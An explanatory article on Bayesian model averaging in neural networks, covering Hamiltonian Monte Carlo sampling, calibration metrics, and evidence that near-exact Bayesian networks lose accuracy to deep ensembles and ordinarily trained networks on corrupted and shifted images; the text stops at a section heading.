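# Why near-exact Bayesian neural networks can fail when the test inputs change

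## What is Bayesian model averaging, and why was it expected to help when inputs change?

Ordinary training gives a neural network a single setting of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over possible settings. It predicts by Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which means running the network with many settings and averaging the predictions, with each counted in proportion to how probable its setting is given the training data.

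Researchers have argued for the Bayesian approach since the 1990s, partly because they hoped it would make networks safer on inputs unlike the training data. A single network often stays confident on such inputs even when it is wrong, while an averaged prediction was expected to become less confident. Nobody can compute the exact average for a network of realistic size, so for years the evidence came from approximations that took less compute, and it was favorable. In 2021, researchers got close to the exact average and found that it did worse than those approximations on many corrupted images.

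### A small classifier and its weights

MNIST, a standard dataset, holds 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trained on it a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which is small enough to make the definitions concrete. An image enters as a list $x$ of 784 pixel values. Unit $j$ in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$:

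$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first. The last layer produces ten numbers, which the softmax function turns into ten probabilities, one for each digit. We write $w$ for all the weights and constants, about 269,000 numbers in total, and $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ on image $x$.

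The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before the network has seen any data. The usual choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. The likelihood is the probability that a given $w$ assigns to all the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, which is a product over the $n$ training images. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

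$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{\int p(w')\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\,dw'}$$

For a new image $x$, the BMA is the average prediction under that posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j)$$

In practice, people compute the sum on the right, using $J$ weight settings drawn from the posterior or from an approximation to it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the sampling method used for the 2021 results, draws from the posterior itself and is exact in the limit of infinite running time.

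The MAP solution (for "maximum a posteriori") is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. Taking logarithms and dropping constants shows what it has to do with ordinary training:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual training loss, $L(w)$. The second comes from the Gaussian prior, and it penalises large weights. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then reads

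$$w \leftarrow \Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\Big)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

so each step first multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one. Engineers call this weight decay, and many use it without any Bayesian intent. If some weight has no effect on the training predictions, its part of $\nabla L$ is zero, only the shrinking remains, and the weight goes to zero.

Ordinary training is in this sense a crude form of Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes it as a BMA in which a single spike at $w_{\text{MAP}}$ replaces the whole posterior. This loses little when the true posterior is sharply peaked, but when the posterior is broad, it ignores many other weight settings that also fit the training data.

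### Three things one might want under shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The training data come from $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and the test data from $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 in a blurred photograph, and so is a 3 on a house-number plate, although it looks quite unlike anything in MNIST.

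"Robustness" under such a shift can mean that the network still gets the answer right, that its confidence still matches its accuracy, or, as people often use the word, that it detects inputs from outside the training distribution. In the second sense, a network whose accuracy on blurred digits drops to 60% should report confidences of around 60%. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested detection separately. They scored predictions on shifted inputs that still had a correct label, but for inputs with no correct label, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, they checked only whether confidence fell.

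Success at one of these does not carry over to the others, and sometimes hinders them. A network that recognises a blurred 3 as confidently as a sharp one is classifying well, but its confidence therefore doesn't indicate that the image is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and also trained it to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. Detection of unfamiliar classes improved on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by over 10%. They also argue that uncertainty about the label is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has whatever feature separates dogs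 from cats.

### Scoring a probability

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the most probable label is correct. The probabilities don't otherwise affect it. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is at most zero, higher is better, and confident mistakes lower it sharply.

Calibration is the property that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

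$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose three classifiers each label ten blurred digits, all 3s or 8s. Each classifier has the same confidence on every image, so all its predictions fall in the same confidence bin.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0 |
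| C | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.44 | 0.20 |

A and B make equally many mistakes, but A is nearly certain each time, and both log-likelihood and ECE penalise this overconfidence. Most people would want C, but ECE ranks it behind B. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of the label is perfectly calibrated, so a perfect ECE is easy to get. Log-likelihood avoids this problem because, in expectation, only the true probabilities maximise it.

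ECE also treats A's overconfidence and C's underconfidence as the same kind of error. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the absolute value and reports a signed version, which is −0.39 for A and +0.20 for C. Binning hides error too, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin cancel, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the binned ECE never exceeds the true error. ECE is therefore best read alongside accuracy and log-likelihood.

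### The case for expecting robustness

The case for Bayesian model averaging starts from a finding by Guo and colleagues that the accurate networks of 2017 were badly overconfident, even on familiar images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), however, found that some later families of image classifiers were both accurate and well calibrated. Wilson and Izmailov argued that "the fundamental reason for miscalibration is ignoring epistemic uncertainty." Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weight setting is right, and more data would reduce it.

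The small MNIST network has 269,000 weights and 60,000 training labels, and very many weight settings fit those labels about equally well. These settings have to agree on images close to the training data, or they would not fit it. Further away, the labels constrain the settings less, so their predictions can differ more. Training that selects one setting discards this disagreement. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of many settings, which lowers confidence where they disagree.

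Take five settings that all fit the training data. On a clean 3, each gives probability 0.95 to "3", and so does their average. On a badly blurred 3, three of them still give 0.95 to "3", while the other two give 0.95 to "8" and 0.05 to "3". The average probability of "3" is now 0.59. No single network in the group is unsure, yet the average is. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, splits the result into two parts:

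$$\underbrace{H\big[\,\overline{p}\,\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H[p_w]}}_{\text{within each network}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $\overline{p}$ is the averaged prediction and $p_w$ is the prediction of one setting. In the example, the total uncertainty is 0.68, of which 0.20 comes from uncertainty within the individual networks and 0.48 from disagreement between them. The MAP solution is a single setting, so it can capture only the 0.20.

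Because the logarithm is concave, the log-likelihood of an averaged prediction is also guaranteed to be at least as high as the average log-likelihood of the individual predictions. This holds on every input, shifted or not. But the guarantee does not cover comparisons with the MAP solution, which is not a typical draw from the posterior. If typical draws are much worse than the MAP solution on some class of images, their average may be worse too.

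The argument gives much more reason to expect lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs than to expect correct answers. Where the training data don't constrain the function, the prior determines which functions go into the average, so the predictions depend on whether the prior favours sensible ones. Wilson and Izmailov recognised this and defended the usual Gaussian prior, arguing that the network's architecture largely determines which functions it favours. They cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. They also drew random weights for a small convolutional network and found that its outputs were more strongly correlated for two MNIST images of the same digit than for images of different digits. These results are decent evidence that the prior groups ordinary images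 reasonably, but neither measures how weight settings drawn from the posterior disagree about a corrupted image.

### What the early tests found

Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, ran the large early comparison. In their CIFAR-10 test, they used a 20-layer network and corrupted the images in 16 ways (blur, fog, noise and so on), at five intensities each. They compared an ordinary single network with several alternatives. Temperature scaling divided that network's outputs before the softmax by a constant fitted on held-out familiar images. The deep ensemble averaged ten networks trained separately from different random starts. Dropout averaged over passes in which randomly chosen units were switched off. Variational inference fitted a simple distribution to the posterior and averaged over draws from that distribution.

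| Method | Median ECE over corruptions | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew. The ensemble held up best, with a median log-likelihood of −0.65 against −1.12 for the single network. Temperature scaling did well under mild corruption but then fell behind the ensemble, which shows that accurate probabilities on familiar data don't guarantee accurate probabilities on other data. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the clean test set but the best scores under heavy shift. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Versions that applied variational inference or dropout only to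 the last layer did no better than the ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Most people rightly read this result as support for averaging over weights. Whether it supported *Bayesian* averaging is less clear, since Ovadia and colleagues classed the winning method, deep ensembles, as non-Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov disputed that label. Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution, and different random starts lead to different regions of high posterior density. Variational inference usually explores only one such region, where different weights may compute nearly the same function. The ensemble could therefore approximate the BMA better. Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a toy regression problem, using 200 runs of HMC as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between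 clusters of data. They then built MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution around each of several separately trained networks, and it beat deep ensembles on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

So methods that covered more of the posterior seemed to hold up better under shift. But only the toy problem had a near-exact answer to compare with. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) noted in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly checked any of the popular approximations against the true posterior on practical networks and datasets. They also noted that a good benchmark score does not show that a method comes close to the true BMA.

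Later work made a rival explanation more plausible. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that ensemble members do disagree more on shifted images, as the argument predicts. But the extra disagreement almost disappeared when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. They also found that a larger single network could match the ensemble's gains. In the 2019 comparison, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their single network and saw no improvement under medium or heavy corruption. Neither result refutes the other, because the two teams used different networks, and Abe and colleagues relied mostly on newly collected photographs and left most of their analysis of artificial corruptions to an appendix.

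Deep ensembles and related methods may have done well because they approximated the posterior, in which case a closer approximation should do even better. If they did well for some other reason, the true BMA might behave quite differently from all of them. Nobody could tell which was right from benchmark scores without having something close to the true BMA for a real image classifier.

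## How close to exact inference can a neural network get?

Izmailov and colleagues tried to supply that reference in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran HMC, which Radford Neal had applied to neural networks in the 1990s, on a 20-layer image classifier. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, regardless of how much computation the method required. Any finite run only approximates the posterior, so the value of the reference depends on how the sampler works and whether they ran it for long enough.

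### One iteration of HMC

A computer can calculate the posterior density at any weight setting, up to a constant factor. Finding settings that contribute much to the average is harder, because almost every random guess in a space of several hundred thousand dimensions fits the data badly. HMC therefore starts from one setting and moves to another that is far away but about as probable. A sequence of these moves is called a chain.

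Let $f(w) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)$, which is the log posterior up to a constant. HMC treats $w$ as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $-f(w)$, so that probable settings lie in the valleys. The particle also has a momentum $m$, with one component for each weight, and its total energy is

$$H(w, m) = -f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$$

Each iteration begins with a random kick: the sampler draws a new $m$ from a standard Gaussian. It then lets the particle slide for a fixed time $\tau$. Since a computer can't follow continuous motion, it takes small "leapfrog" steps of size $\Delta$:

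$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

The gradient pulls the particle towards more probable weights, and the momentum carries it past them and up the other side. After $\tau/\Delta$ steps it has reached a new position $w'$ with momentum $m'$. The sampler accepts $w'$ with probability

$$\min\big\{1,\ \exp\big(H(w, m) - H(w', m')\big)\big\}$$

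and otherwise stays at $w$ and counts that setting again.

Hamiltonian dynamics conserve energy, so HMC would accept every proposal if it simulated them exactly. Leapfrog steps introduce small energy errors, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for them so that the chain's long-run distribution is still the posterior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) identifies this correction as what distinguishes HMC from gradient-based optimisation. Smaller leapfrog steps require more computation but lead to fewer rejections. In a trial on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found an average acceptance probability of 72% at a step size of $10^{-5}$ and 12.5% at $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$.

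The sliding time $\tau$ matters just as much. Suppose there is only one weight, and its distribution is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. The particle then behaves like a mass on a spring:

$$w(t) = w_0 \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m_0 \sin(t/\alpha)$$

At $t = \pi\alpha/2$ the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so $w = \alpha m_0$. Because $m_0$ is a new standard Gaussian draw, $w$ is an exact draw from the target distribution and is independent of $w_0$. Stopping after half that time would leave $w$ strongly correlated with $w_0$, and continuing for twice as long would give $w = -w_0$, which is completely determined by the old value.

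The posterior of a neural network isn't Gaussian, but the researchers argued that the prior largely determines the posterior's scale. Their samples supported this, since most individual weights had a standard deviation close to the prior's. They therefore set the trajectory length $\tau$ to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. In their tests, longer trajectories gave better accuracy and log-likelihood. This rule requires tens of thousands of leapfrog steps per iteration, whereas earlier attempts on neural networks had mostly used 100 or fewer.

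### Why small batches of data give biased samples

Every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the whole training set. Ordinary training uses small random batches instead, and so do some samplers. The simplest is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes a gradient step on a batch and adds Gaussian noise. It skips the accept-or-reject step, which would require the full dataset, and its gradient is noisy because each batch is only a sample of the data.

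The one-weight Gaussian shows what this does. Let $\varepsilon$ be the step size, $g$ the batch noise with variance $v$, and $\xi$ a standard Gaussian draw. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(-\frac{w}{\alpha^2} + g\Big) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

The variance that this update leaves unchanged, and to which the chain therefore settles, is

$$\text{Var}(w) = \alpha^2\,\frac{1 + \varepsilon v/4}{1 - \varepsilon/(4\alpha^2)}$$

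The correct value is $\alpha^2$. Skipping the accept-or-reject step adds the second term in the denominator, and batch noise adds the second term in the numerator. Both make the distribution too wide. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ removes both errors, but then the chain hardly moves. Izmailov and colleagues expected the same tendency in real networks. HMC on the full dataset has neither bias, so they used it despite the computation it required.

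### The 2021 runs

Their main network was ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, about as many as the small MNIST network. They replaced its usual batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the whole batch, with filter response normalization, which treats each image separately. With batch normalization, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into a product over images. They also replaced the usual ReLU non-linearity, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth function, because a smoother landscape led to fewer rejections.

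They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so that each of the 512 chips had exactly 80. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the rule for $\tau$ gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. The gradient at the end of one step is reused at the start of the next, so each step takes one pass over the data (an epoch). One sample took about an hour. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 iterations of each, and kept the next 240.

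| Method | Weight settings averaged | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 500 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 25,000 |
| SGLD, five chains | 4,500 | 50,000 |
| HMC, three chains | 720 | over 60 million |

HMC therefore used over 2,000 times as much computation as the deep ensemble, and the researchers did not propose it as a practical method. They also ran it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

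None of the methods used data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Random copies would make $f(w)$ random, so HMC could not compute the exact gradient or the exact acceptance probability. Averaging the log probability of the correct label over all copies of an image would remove the randomness, but the exponential of that average is a geometric mean of probabilities. When the predictions for the copies differ, these geometric means sum to less than one over the labels, so they aren't a proper likelihood, and it is unclear what a posterior built on them would mean. Counting every copy as a separate image would overstate how much data there is. Leaving augmentation out kept the comparison fair, but it made the networks weaker than those people use in practice. The single network reached only 83.4% accuracy on the clean test images.

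### Did the chains converge?

Nobody can prove that a chain has run for long enough, because a region that it never visited may hold most of the probability. What one can do is start several chains in different places and check whether they end up with the same distribution. The $\hat{R}$ statistic does this for any single quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability. With $M$ chains of $N$ samples each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the $M$ chain averages. The definition that Izmailov and colleagues give then simplifies to

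$$\hat{R} = \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is tiny and $\hat{R}$ is close to 1, but $V$ is large compared with $W$ if each chain is stuck in its own region. With three chains of 240 samples, $\hat{R}$ reaches 1.1, the threshold they used, when the standard deviation of the chain averages is about 0.28 times the typical spread within a chain.

On the clean CIFAR-10 test set, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1, and on IMDB about 98% did. Most individual weights also had a low $\hat{R}$, but for some it was very large, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over weights.

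Disagreement about weights is not necessarily a problem. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so two chains can have very different weights and still make similar predictions. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for wider use of sampling, call weight-by-weight diagnostics uninformative for such networks. They are also wary of diagnostics based on predictions, which can make chains look more alike than they are.

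Izmailov and colleagues also found that, with the total computation held fixed, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood rose slowly with the number of discarded iterations and levelled off at around 50. On a toy regression problem, two chains gave almost identical predictions, even far from the data. They reported finding no evidence of poor convergence in the predictions. But the checks on the image classifier used familiar images, on which the training data force the chains to agree.

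### The chains disagree more on corrupted images

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested the 2021 team's released samples on corrupted images. They averaged the predictions within each chain and counted how often all three chains chose the same label. All three agreed on 90% of images in the clean test set, but on fewer than 60% for some corruptions.

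Chains of 240 samples would differ by chance alone. To estimate by how much, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by drawing samples from the first chain with replacement. These agreed on at least 94% of images under every corruption, so chance does not explain the gap. Resampling treats neighbouring samples as independent, so it understates the chance variation if they are correlated, but strong correlation would also mean that the chain explores slowly. At the highest corruption intensity, the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, and the second chain was less accurate than the other two on all of them. The team concluded that a fourth chain would probably find something the first three had missed, and that the released samples do not faithfully represent the BMA.

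They are right that the samples fall short of the exact posterior. Figures in the original paper were already evidence of this. Izmailov and colleagues compared the top label from one chain with that from the other two combined, and agreement fell from 94% on clean images to 86% on corrupted ones. The chains still agreed with each other more than any of the approximations that take less computation agreed with HMC. On the corrupted images, the best of these agreed with HMC 81% of the time, and a deep ensemble 79%. Counting labels also exaggerates the disagreement, since a small change in probability can flip the top label of a badly corrupted image. "Exact" inference for this network therefore means the closest available approximation, which is less close on corrupted images than on clean ones.

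### Which conclusions need full convergence?

Three chains that differ by up to 8% are not enough to determine the true BMA's precise accuracy on a given corruption, or whether it would narrowly beat or narrowly lose to another method. They may also underestimate that accuracy, because averaging over more regions of the posterior usually improves it.

Imperfect sampling is less likely to account for large gaps in accuracy. Accuracy averaged over all corruptions was six points higher for deep ensembles than for HMC, and its standard deviation between HMC runs was about one point. Unexplored regions of the posterior could reverse that ranking only if they contained much more robust networks than all three chains had found.

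Some of the later evidence comes from smaller networks, which are easier to sample with HMC. For *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the small MNIST network and a small convolutional one, each of which took hours on eight processors. But they used a single chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first ten. A single chain has no $\hat{R}$, so these experiments only partly address the objection.

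Sharma and colleagues provide a better-sampled case. They ran eight chains on a small network for each of three numerical datasets, sampling only some of the weights and fixing the rest at their MAP values. For each dataset, they also made a version of the test that held out the examples in the middle 10% of one input's range. As they sampled more weights, performance on these gaps first improved and then worsened, so they found the same kind of failure with more chains. However, they tuned the weight of the likelihood relative to the prior, and on two of the three datasets they multiplied the log-likelihood by 6 or 8, so these were not samples from the standard posterior.

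The explanation for the failure depends least on whether the sampler converged. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if an input is zero in every training example, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the others, then that weight's posterior is exactly its prior. The proof concerns the true posterior and involves no sampler. HMC also samples such weights especially well. The data exert no force on them, so under a Gaussian prior each one moves like a mass on a spring, and a trajectory length of $\pi\alpha/2$ gives it a new independent value at every accepted proposal. Poor exploration elsewhere in the posterior doesn't change this. The proof doesn't establish how much these random weights reduce accuracy, which has to be measured in experiments.

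### Newer samplers

Researchers have since greatly reduced the compute needed for sampling, largely by no longer requiring it to be exact. Some methods use microcanonical dynamics, in which the particle moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduced a version that runs several chains, each starting from a separately trained network. This avoids the long search for good weights, but the method still needs the gradient over the full dataset.

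Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the method to small batches. They use the batch noise as the source of randomness and prove that this gives the wrong distribution when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian, uneven noise raised their measure of bias from 0.003 to 0.245, and rescaling each direction by its estimated noise reduced the bias to 0.038. They replace the accept-or-reject test with a rule that undoes any step with an unusually large energy error. They acknowledge that some bias remains.

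In return, the method handles much larger networks than HMC did in 2021. The team sampled an image classifier with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, another with 22 million on a subset of ImageNet, and a small language model with 10.8 million. On CIFAR-10 the log-likelihood was −0.26, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble. An older minibatch sampler, a version of SGLD that periodically raises and lowers its step size, did just as well on CIFAR-10, so the result is stronger evidence for sampling in general than for microcanonical dynamics.

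Sommer and Rügamer list larger cases from other groups, including an image network with 73 million weights and a language model, Llama 3, in which 218 million of 8 billion weights were treated as random. They argue that sampling now takes about as long as training when the chain starts from a trained network, but concede that "no one can guarantee convergence in practice" for networks of realistic size. In their view, the starting point and the limited number of samples usually cause more error than skipping the accept-or-reject step.

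These advances have so far added little to what was learned about shifted inputs from the 2021 runs. In their main experiments, Sommer and colleagues test on the same kind of data they train on. Only one of the results that Sommer and Rügamer tabulate, the one on Llama 3, involves unfamiliar inputs, and it measures how well they are detected. Sampling raised the detection score from 0.80 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), while the model's loss on English text got slightly worse. A good score from one of these samplers on corrupted images would also be hard to interpret, because a chain that starts from a trained network and runs briefly may stay close to it. The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives the 2021 HMC samples as the gold standard for comparisons with the posterior itself.

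## What happened when near-exact networks met corrupted and unfamiliar images?

Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging the HMC samples worked better on familiar data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews than a single network or a deep ensemble of 50 networks, in both accuracy and log-likelihood. It also almost always matched or beat the alternatives on five small regression tasks. The ranking changed when they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images.

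### The 20-layer network

The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of altered CIFAR-10 test images. The team used the same 16 corruptions and five intensities as Ovadia and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, all corruptions and intensities | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.4 |
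| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.5 |

Each figure is a mean over three runs, which for HMC are the three chains. On the corrupted images, HMC and the single network tied, with accuracies 0.13 points apart and a standard deviation of 1.8 points between the single network's runs. The ensemble was clearly better than both. Izmailov and colleagues describe Bayesian networks as less robust than conventionally trained ones. HMC's accuracy did drop more, and it lost its whole six-point lead over the single network, but on average it did not end up less accurate.

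The average of all 720 HMC samples (the BMA) was clearly less accurate than one ordinarily trained network (the MAP solution) at high corruption intensities and on particular corruptions. The gap was most striking for pixelation, which replaces the image with coarse blocks. People can still easily recognise what the images show at the strongest setting, but the BMA labelled 44% of them correctly and the MAP solution 69%. HMC also did consistently worse than deep ensembles. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, retested the released samples and found them less accurate than an ensemble at every intensity.

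It is unusual for a method to go from five points ahead to 25 points behind when the test data shift. In their follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually also more accurate on related shifted data.

The first team also looked at individual HMC samples. They trained the small MNIST network on clean digits and tested it on digits with added Gaussian noise. As the noise grew, the accuracy of the BMA fell much faster than that of an ordinary network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the ordinary network still got nearly 60% of the digits right, whereas a single HMC sample got only about 20%. Individual HMC samples are also worse than an ordinary network on clean images, but averaging them more than makes up for it there, which it no longer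 does under heavy noise.

### Smaller networks and more kinds of shift

In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues tested many more shifts, using the small fully connected MNIST network and a small convolutional one. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and they trained it separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the BMA with a single MAP solution and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

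Their two main priors were the usual Gaussian, with a variance of 1/100 for each weight, and a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it favours many tiny weights and a few large ones. They searched over the scale of each prior and reported the best setting, so a badly chosen scale is unlikely to explain the results.

Each BMA averaged the 90 samples kept from a single chain. To check that this was enough, the team ran a longer chain on the fully connected network and compared accuracy after 100 and 1,200 samples. On most corruptions, the two differed by about one point or less. The largest change was on digits with a stripe across them, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 38.0%. More samples from the same chain would therefore not have closed the larger gaps.

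The corrupted digits came from MNIST-C, a collection of 15 corruptions, to which they added strong Gaussian noise. For the fully connected network with a Gaussian prior, they report these accuracies:

| Test images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
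| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The two methods are practically equal on clean digits, but HMC trails by 0 to 28 points on corrupted ones. Its failure on the brightness corruption is odd, because lightening the whole image, including the background, hardly affects how easily a person can read the digit.

The convolutional network did even worse on some of these corruptions. With the Laplace prior, its accuracy on the brightness and fog corruptions fell to random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%. With the Gaussian prior, it classified only 32.7% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise. The ensemble was consistently more accurate than the BMA across the MNIST-C corruptions, and a single MAP solution also beat the BMA on many of them.

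Shearing, scaling, rotating and shifting, which move the digit around without adding anything to it, harmed the BMA least compared with the other methods. Even so, the fully connected network did eight points worse than MAP on scaling. Noise and brightness changes did much more relative harm, and any explanation of the failure has to account for this difference. How different a corrupted image looks to a person evidently doesn't determine how much worse the BMA does than other methods.

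On CIFAR-10, the team tested 18 corruptions and reported results mainly for intensity 4. The BMA again had the highest accuracy on clean images, above both MAP and the ensemble, but was again less accurate than a single MAP solution on most corruptions, including all four kinds of noise tested. Both the 20-layer network and this much smaller one were most vulnerable to noise and blur, so the pattern does not seem specific to one architecture.

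Corruptions are artificial, so the team also tested on images from other sources. They tested networks trained on handwritten MNIST digits on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after cropping the photographs and converting them to grey. The fully connected networks were all about equally accurate, but with the convolutional network, the BMA was nearly 20 points less accurate than both MAP and the ensemble.

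The other test used STL-10, a collection of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. On those nine classes, the BMA was more accurate than MAP but much less accurate than the ensemble. The shift from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 is milder than the one from handwriting to house numbers, because both collections consist of natural photographs. The BMA also beat MAP when the training images contained extra pixels that revealed the label and the test images did not.

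On a poster for the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues claim that Bayesian networks "underperform Deep Ensembles and MAP solutions over a wide range of shifts". The evidence for the comparison with deep ensembles is strong, since the ensemble did better under nearly every shift they tried. The comparison with MAP depends much more on the shift. The Bayesian networks did much worse than MAP under noise, brightness changes and strong pixelation, about the same over all of CIFAR-10-C for the large network, and better on STL-10.

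### Training on fifty images

The same weakness can appear even when the test inputs don't shift. Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on very small subsets of MNIST and tested it on clean digits.

| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

Averaging lowered the result by 13 points with 50 training images and by nine with 100, and the difference had disappeared at 1,000. This goes against a common argument for Bayesian methods, that averaging should help most when data are scarce because many different weight settings then fit the data.

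The test digits came from the same source as the training digits, so strictly speaking there was no covariate shift. But 50 training digits show only some of the ways digits vary, so ordinary test digits will differ from them in ways that the 50 don't differ from each other. This resembles a shift, and the team expected the failure for the same reason. The experiment was small, with one architecture and one dataset, and they describe it as a starting point for further work.

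### Did the averaged network at least know that it was unsure?

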